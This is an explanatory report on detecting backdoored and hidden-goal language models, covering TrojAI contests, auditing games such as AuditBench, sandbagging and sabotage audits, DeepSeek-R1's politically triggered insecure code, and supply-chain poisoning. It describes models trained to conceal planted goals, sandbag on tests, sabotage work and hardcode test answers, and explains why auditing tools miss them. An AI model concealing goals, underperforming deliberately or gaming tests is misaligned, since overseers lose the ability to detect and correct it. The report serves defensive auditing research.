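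This was a mild test, since all three rounds involved the same task. When TrojAI moved to a new kind of model, such as from image models to language models, the teams had to do substantial work to adapt their methods. Even within one task, no contest could cover much of the possible variety. In the February 2021 round, the evaluators analysed about 300 models, out of about 900 million possible combinations of settings.

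Some detectors also overfitted to the models that teams had for practice. In the last of the three image rounds, one team's early submissions did very well on the practice models but badly on hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the practice models but much better on the hidden ones, and met the programme's target.

In an April 2024 contest round on language models, two teams' inversion detectors had an AUROC of 1.00, which is practically perfect. This shows that inversion can work on the kinds of trigger that the organisers planted. But inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, and Reese and colleagues are concerned with triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They call large language models an unsolved security challenge and say that the models' many possible inputs make traditional detection infeasible.

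TrojAI also found "natural Trojans", which are weaknesses that arise in clean models without an attacker. For example, if most of the cows in a classifier's training images stand on grass, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Someone could exploit such a weakness much like a planted trigger. When a scanner finds an input with a strong effect, the model therefore has a real fault, but an attacker may not have planted it.

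### What each tool requires

These tools have different requirements, but all of them need access to the model's weights or activations, so a customer who can only send prompts cannot use them.

| Tool | Clean reference | Trigger it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | None | A fixed string that the model has memorised |
| Activation matching, Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model, preferably from the same family | One close in meaning to some of the test prompts |
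| Activation differences, Kumar | The exact model from before fine-tuning | Any form, if the test prompts include it |
| Trigger inversion in TrojAI, Reese and colleagues | None in principle, though teams had sample models for tuning | A small and consistent one |
| Weight analysis in TrojAI, Reese and colleagues | Similar models, both clean and backdoored | Any form, if it leaves a statistical trace in the weights |

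The memorisation scanner requires the least from the defender, but it makes the strongest assumption about the attack, which is that the backdoor came from training examples the model can repeat. BadEdit and Lazarus change weights directly, so the edited model may have no such examples to repeat. An auditor has a better chance of detecting those edits by examining the weights alone.

Comparing the two models' activations is most useful when fine-tuning has changed too many weights for a direct weight comparison to be clear. But the defender still has to guess which prompts to run through the models.

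Activation matching makes that guess easier because a prompt that only resembles the trigger can be enough. The agent backdoor that responded to a file path containing a particular company's name might also be detectable on other requests that mention the company, although nobody has tested this. The defender's prompts would still have to include that company or something close to it.

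## Auditing games: investigators search for a planted goal

Unlike a scanner, which puts every model through the same steps, an investigator can follow up anything that looks odd. Auditing games test how well investigators do this. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal or behaviour, and the investigators try to discover it without being told what it is. The organisers know the answer, so they can count successes. They can also measure how much each kind of access helps by choosing whether investigators may use the model's weights, its training data or only its replies.

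### The game of March 2025

Most later auditing games build on one run by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the model in that game as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. The habits all served the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

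*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic planted the goal. Anthropic first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films or include needless decimal places. It then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Hiding this also served the planted goal, because one of the supposed biases was an extremely low score for any answer admitting that flaws in this training might affect a model's behaviour.

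The researchers left five biases out of the later training as a test. When Sheshadri's team repeated the process with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, their version exploited those five as well. It had been trained on text describing them but not on examples of exploiting them, so it had learned a general aim as well as a set of habits.

Four human teams investigated the original model and three of them found the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

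### Conversation, interpretability and data search

Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly about its goal in that game had a 0 per cent success rate under realistic conditions. Marks's team did a little better with requests that the concealment training had not covered. The model revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples when it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4 per cent when it continued a text about a strangely behaving assistant. Neither method worked on the Llama version, so investigators cannot rely on them.

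Sparse autoencoders let the investigators examine the model's internal activations as well as its words. But Anthropic had trained the original autoencoder on the model's activations, including those for the synthetic documents. The autoencoder's success therefore depended partly on the training data, and someone who had only the weights might have done worse.

Sheshadri's team tested this with a standard autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama model. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that was active whenever their model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by encouraging the user to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents. In the ordinary model, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology. The researchers already knew the planted goal when they picked out the feature, and they did not run an auditing game, so they do not know whether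 it would have led investigators to the goal.

Searching the training data was comparatively easy because the documents described the biases in plain English. This game therefore favoured investigators who had access to the data. An attacker who planted the goal another way would leave no such documents.

### Automated investigators

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and few have the skills to play it well. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced language-model agents that can play the same game many times from the same starting point. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the planted goal in 13 per cent of attempts. It often stuck with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine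 their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

Combining the agents' findings is a separate task. If ten agents each had an independent 13 per cent chance of finding the goal, at least one would find it about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but the right answer would still have to be picked out from the nine or so wrong ones.

Anthropic found that data search and interpretability tools were both key to finding the planted goal. The agents may succeed less often on other models, because the researchers used this game both to develop and to test them.

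### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one goal cannot show which tools work in general. AuditBench contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours across them. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

Sheshadri and Ewart's team planted each behaviour in two ways, training models either on example conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method. In their announcement of the benchmark, they report that before this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9 per cent. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

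The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could make ten guesses, and it investigated every model 16 times with each tool set. The table gives its overall success rate with several of these tool sets. "Automated" means a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and returned all the results.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
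|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, writing the user's messages, or completing raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's reply, automated | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
| Completing raw text, automated | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

How the researchers had trained the model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but only 22.2 per cent on those trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training. With automated text completion, the agent found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of investigations of document-trained models. On the hardest models, 9 of the 12 tools made the agent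 less successful than conversation alone, and the best raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

Five of the tools read or changed the model's activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models given the stronger concealment training.

### Why a good tool may not help

An investigator can ignore or misread useful evidence from a tool. One model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The agent also never used text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available. The automated version probably did so much better because the agent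 did not have to think of good prompts.

Honesty steering misled the agent. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false confessions.

But a poor result may be due to a particular version of a tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* rebuilt the honesty tool with new example texts and applied the vector differently. On the document-trained models, this 2026 version found 83 to 91 per cent of behaviours, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original tool and 42 to 44 per cent for an investigator without steering. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report what they have learned, also outperformed every earlier tool on AuditBench. So the low AuditBench scores of tools that used activations in early 2026 were not a fixed limit.

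Investigators may also have failed in some cases because the planted behaviour was too weak to find easily. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the benchmark's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen. Only seven passed. The main Llama models, however, all showed their behaviours more often than ordinary Llama.

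### Adding innocent models

Every AuditBench model has something to find, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an investigator would accuse a clean one. The UK AI Security Institute's game did include clean models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which were "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on some tests of ability. A password in the prompt made these two stop sandbagging, like a backdoor in reverse. The team that made the models also gave some of them harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, to create false alarms.

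The investigators lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes. They missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models. This shows that a determined opponent can make innocent models look like sandbaggers. It does not show that the investigators were worse than guessing, because with so few models, tossing a coin for each would get one or none right about 19 per cent of the time.

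The investigators then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

This remedy would be hard to apply to an ordinary backdoor because it requires training on inputs that trigger the misbehavior. The investigators had those inputs because the sandbaggers misbehaved on the test questions themselves. Training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging didn't help, much as ordinary safety training didn't remove the sleeper agents' backdoor.

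Investigators did much better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that did not sabotage it. A researcher with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

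### Why real attacks may be harder to find

The AuditBench agent knew that a behaviour existed, could guess ten times and stopped after a set amount of work. Some investigators are also told what kind of behaviour to look for. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the researchers told automated auditors to look for a preference, but not what the model preferred. A real defender may not know whether there is anything to find or what kind of thing it would be, and has no one to confirm a correct guess. A list of ten suspicions, at most one of them right, would be a weak reason to reject a model.

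Triggers make the search harder still. An investigator needs to try about 3/q prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that appears on a share q of prompts. A habit that shows up in one answer in 20 takes about 60 prompts to find. A backdoor that one prompt in a million sets off takes about three million, unless the investigator has some clue about the trigger. The model in the March 2025 game was much closer to the first case, since its goal affected dozens of ordinary tasks.

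Lamerton and Roger built a harder case. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of a kind that favoured that politician. The models did this in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar ones that did not. Auditors who did not know the politician never exposed the loyalty with any of five questioning methods, even when they knew the condition. When they knew the politician but not the condition, the best method succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

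These models were also somewhat unreliable. When Petri was told both the politician and the condition, it brought out the behaviour in only 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. This made the loyalty harder to find, but would also make it less useful to an attacker.

AuditBench has one encouraging result for triggered behaviour. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the agent rarely found it through conversation. When the agent used the automated tool that makes a model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. Microsoft's memorisation scanner also relies on models' tendency to reproduce training examples.

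### Training data compared with weights

With access to the training data, the March 2025 model is easy to expose. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that a keyword search finds the problem in seconds. Without the data, the best results come from a method that turns activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation h in words, and another to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

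‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out important information gives a poor reconstruction, so the descriptions become more informative. They can still include false details, and the researchers mostly look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

Agents with these descriptions could find the goal without seeing the training data. According to Dubach, they succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, four to five times as often as agents with other tools. Access to the weights therefore helped, but much less than a text search can.

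The method has also helped in a real audit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Nobody had planted this problem, but the auditors had a visible symptom to start from.

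Searching the training data also worked better than talking to the model for finding the secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random examples were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, seven examples got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When 3.125 per cent was poisoned, three examples got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned.

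This would be much less effective on pretraining data. The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, so a monitor would have to rate more than 600,000 passages of equal length, on average, to come across one of them. If it gave the highest rating to about 2 per cent of clean passages, as in the 3.125 per cent test, it would also flag around 13,000 of them.

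Access to the training data helps even less when the examples do not show the planted behaviour, as with Phantom Transfer. It does not help at all when someone has edited the weights directly, as in BadEdit or Lazarus.

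## Cases outside the laboratory and the problem of proving intent

Outside an auditing game, anyone who finds suspicious behaviour in a model also has to work out how it got there and whether somebody intended it.

As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented public case of an attacker using a backdoor in a language model's weights against real users. PoisonGPT was a demonstration. Pogorelec reported in November that Microsoft had not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique.

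### Malicious code and malicious weights

People use the phrase "poisoned model" for two different problems, one of which is ordinary malware. Some model file formats can hold program code as well as weights, and the code runs when someone opens the file. Scanners can look for such code, and newer formats prevent the problem by storing only numbers.

A backdoor in a model's weights contains no code for a scanner to find. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, write that code review and similar checks almost never reveal such triggers. They also mention real incidents on Hugging Face and GitHub, but a malicious file on either site is not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in weights.

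Attacks on the software around models are much better documented. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two malicious releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building agents. They appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and stole login credentials for cloud and code-hosting services whenever Python started. The attackers did not need to wait for a trigger or understand neural networks. An attacker who can get code onto developers' machines this way has little reason to tamper with a model's weights, at least while such thefts still work.

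### What the lack of cases shows

Banerjee, in an essay on sabotage of AI systems, warns of survivorship bias. The most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about, since victims dislike admitting that someone compromised their systems and attackers gain nothing by advertising. Suppose N backdoors are in use, and each has an independent chance d that someone will find and report it. The chance that none comes to light is

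(1 − d)^N

If each backdoor has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 backdoors would all stay hidden. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, at least one would almost certainly be found. Nobody knows the true figure. It is probably higher for a backdoor that downloads a program than for one that slightly worsens a model's advice, because many companies watch their network traffic. But a security team might clean an infected machine without tracing the download back to the model.

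Attackers have opportunities to put backdoors in open-weight models. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes research from the company ProjectDiscovery on models that third parties have fine-tuned, merged or altered to remove refusals. Users often download these models without checking the weights, and the researchers say "almost nothing you run today would notice" a backdoor in one.

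### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The closest thing to a public case involves DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The US security company CrowdStrike tested the model and found that it wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain political subjects (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

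The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and put an instruction before each one describing whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The description had no bearing on the task. They sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instruction, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model rated each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also rated 85 of the answers as a check, which showed that the second model was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

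When the prompt did not describe what the code was for, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 per cent. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". The company also reports that the model wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

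DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while the Western models that CrowdStrike tested almost always wrote it. Before refusing, DeepSeek-R1 often worked out a detailed plan in its visible reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". No outside filter was present, so the refusals must come from the weights.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website, using a prompt with several of the sensitive subjects. The site worked, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's pages and see users' data. Every repeat had severe flaws, and 35 per cent stored passwords insecurely, though the report does not give the number of repeats. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

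### How strong the evidence is

Each version of the instruction received 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, its 19 per cent is about 48. Treating the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.272 × 0.728 / 250 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 250) ≈ 0.038

The gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about 3 per cent of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. CrowdStrike calls several of its results statistically significant but does not explain how it corrected for making so many comparisons. It also gives no rate for industrial control systems outside Tibet, so part of the gap may be unrelated to Tibet.

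Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern. The significant results CrowdStrike reports cluster around subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training a version of Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, showed much the same pattern, often more strongly.

CrowdStrike sells protection against security threats, and its report ends with an offer to try its product. A headline figure of "up to 50%" also sounds worse than a rise of 8.2 points. But the company published its test design and a list of its descriptions, with some company names removed, and anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the test. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists CrowdStrike's earlier account of the work as an incident that caused indirect harm, but it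 describes only the harm that insecure code could cause if someone used it.

### Planted trigger or side effect?

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have added training to make its models comply. CrowdStrike suggests that this training taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. It calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, but did not test this explanation.

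One way to weigh the two explanations is to ask how much more likely the evidence is under one than under the other:

odds of planting after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if planted) / P(evidence if a side effect)

The political pattern barely changes the odds that the sabotage was deliberate. A saboteur working for the Chinese government might choose Tibet as a trigger, but training a model to handle political topics in a certain way would also make it treat Tibet differently.

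The effect's small size suggests an accident. The trigger in Sleeper Agents raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, whereas someone relying on the Tibet effect would get about one extra vulnerable answer for every 12 requests (1 / 0.082). That person would also have little control over which flaw appeared. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code was not even valid in the requested language, so it would be useless to an attacker who wanted the victim to run it. If an investigator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion of planting and thinks an accident is four times as likely as planting to produce such a weak, untidy effect, the suspicion falls to about 3 per cent. Some suspicion remains because an attacker might choose a weak effect so that it looks like bias.

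Better evidence would have to come from the training process. If DeepSeek's data contained many examples that paired these subjects with insecure code, it would be much more likely that the effect was planted. Clean-looking data would not rule out planting, since Phantom Transfer hid a preference in examples that filters and a reviewing model could not distinguish from ordinary ones. Copies of the model saved during training would help more, because they could show when the effect first appeared. If it first appeared during political training that included no code, it would almost certainly be a side effect.

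Outsiders do not have those records, but they could train another open model to follow similar political rules, without any examples of code, and test whether its code for Tibetan users got worse. If it did, such training could explain DeepSeek's results without anyone having planted the flaw. They could also test whether the model's translations and spreadsheets got worse, as they should if it works less well for certain groups in general. That effect might extend to groups that governments everywhere condemn. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State in its descriptions, but its report gives no rate for that group.

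Banerjee distinguishes ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties as forms of sabotage. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour would be hard to classify this way even if somebody had intended it, because it is a bias that appears in response to certain inputs, as a backdoor does. Proof that someone planted a trigger would not identify who did it. The developer, a single employee, a supplier of training data or a person who posts text on the web could have done it, and the weights do not record who changed them.

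Users face the same insecure code whether or not anyone intended it. CrowdStrike advises testing a coding assistant in the setting where it will be used, since general benchmarks would not include these prompts.

### Other people's datasets and checkpoints

Companies that build on open models depend on files from strangers. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* notes that an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers already trust. A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it may also inherit a backdoor, since research cited in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, found that backdoors can persist through later adaptation and carry over to new tasks. Models can inherit harmful traits in the same way without an attacker, as the smaller DeepSeek model shows.

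In July 2026, in one of two demonstrations that year concerning this kind of supply, Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open-weight model. The Taiwanese news report *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) describes her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that the work took about an hour and cost under $100. A French news report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, adds that such a backdoor activates only under particular conditions and can run code remotely or steal confidential data. Cost is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, but the attacker would still have to persuade someone to use the altered copy.

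In November, Microsoft described the same danger for coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) explains that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine. Minnich and two others from that team also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoored reasoning models that work as coding agents. It reports success rates of up to 96.2 per cent, with a trigger that can appear anywhere in the material the agent reads. The backdoor could work with several agent programs or with only one. Microsoft's neuron edits had been much less reliable when one edit had to work with several programs.

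The altered models could also score higher than the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, so a user comparing checkpoints might choose one because it performs best. Most of the backdoors in earlier experiments left scores about the same, which gave users no reason to prefer the backdoored model.

### Defences that do not require understanding the network

A valid signature on a model shows that the file has not changed since someone with the secret key signed it, but not that the file was clean when it was signed or that the signer was the key's rightful owner.

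Attackers exploited this limit in June 2026. *AI Security Incident Case*, from the security company NSFOCUS, reports that the people behind a worm called Miasma hijacked publishing credentials for a group of Red Hat software packages and released malicious versions of 32 packages with integrity signatures. A user who checked only for a signature would have seen nothing wrong. The packages were ordinary software, but someone who stole a model publisher's credentials could release malicious weights in the same way.

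Provenance records reach further back. For every stage of training, a developer can record the hashes of four things:

starting checkpoint + datasets + training program → resulting checkpoint

Each training stage starts from the result of the previous one, so anyone who inspects the records can spot a missing or altered step. If a dataset later turns out to contain poison, the developer can look up which models trained on it and return to the last checkpoint before it was used. Such a record would also help investigators work out when DeepSeek-R1's odd behaviour began. But the record is only as trustworthy as the people who keep it, unless someone else watches the training or repeats it. Even an accurate record may include a dataset that nobody has yet recognised as poisoned.

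Limits on an agent's permissions work even when all of these checks fail. An agent that repairs a web server, for instance, probably does not need the passwords for other systems, and if it has no access to them, a trigger cannot make it reveal them. Microsoft recommends human approval for actions such as running commands and changing permissions, according to Pogorelec.

Permissions do much less against a payload that falls within the agent's job. A coding agent has to write code, and writing insecure code needs no special access. The remedy is to check its code with the same tests, scanners and human reviewers that a company would use for a new employee's work. Suppose this review catches 80 per cent of vulnerable answers, whatever caused them. At DeepSeek-R1's rates, 3.8 per cent of all answers would be vulnerable and pass review in the ordinary case, and 5.4 per cent in the Tibetan one.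 An attacker who designed subtle flaws would get more of them past review.

A reviewer who has to approve 200 harmless commands a day will soon stop reading them and may approve a harmful one. Reviewers are more effective if the company asks them about only a few kinds of action, such as sending data outside the company or releasing code to customers, and automatically blocks most other dangerous actions.
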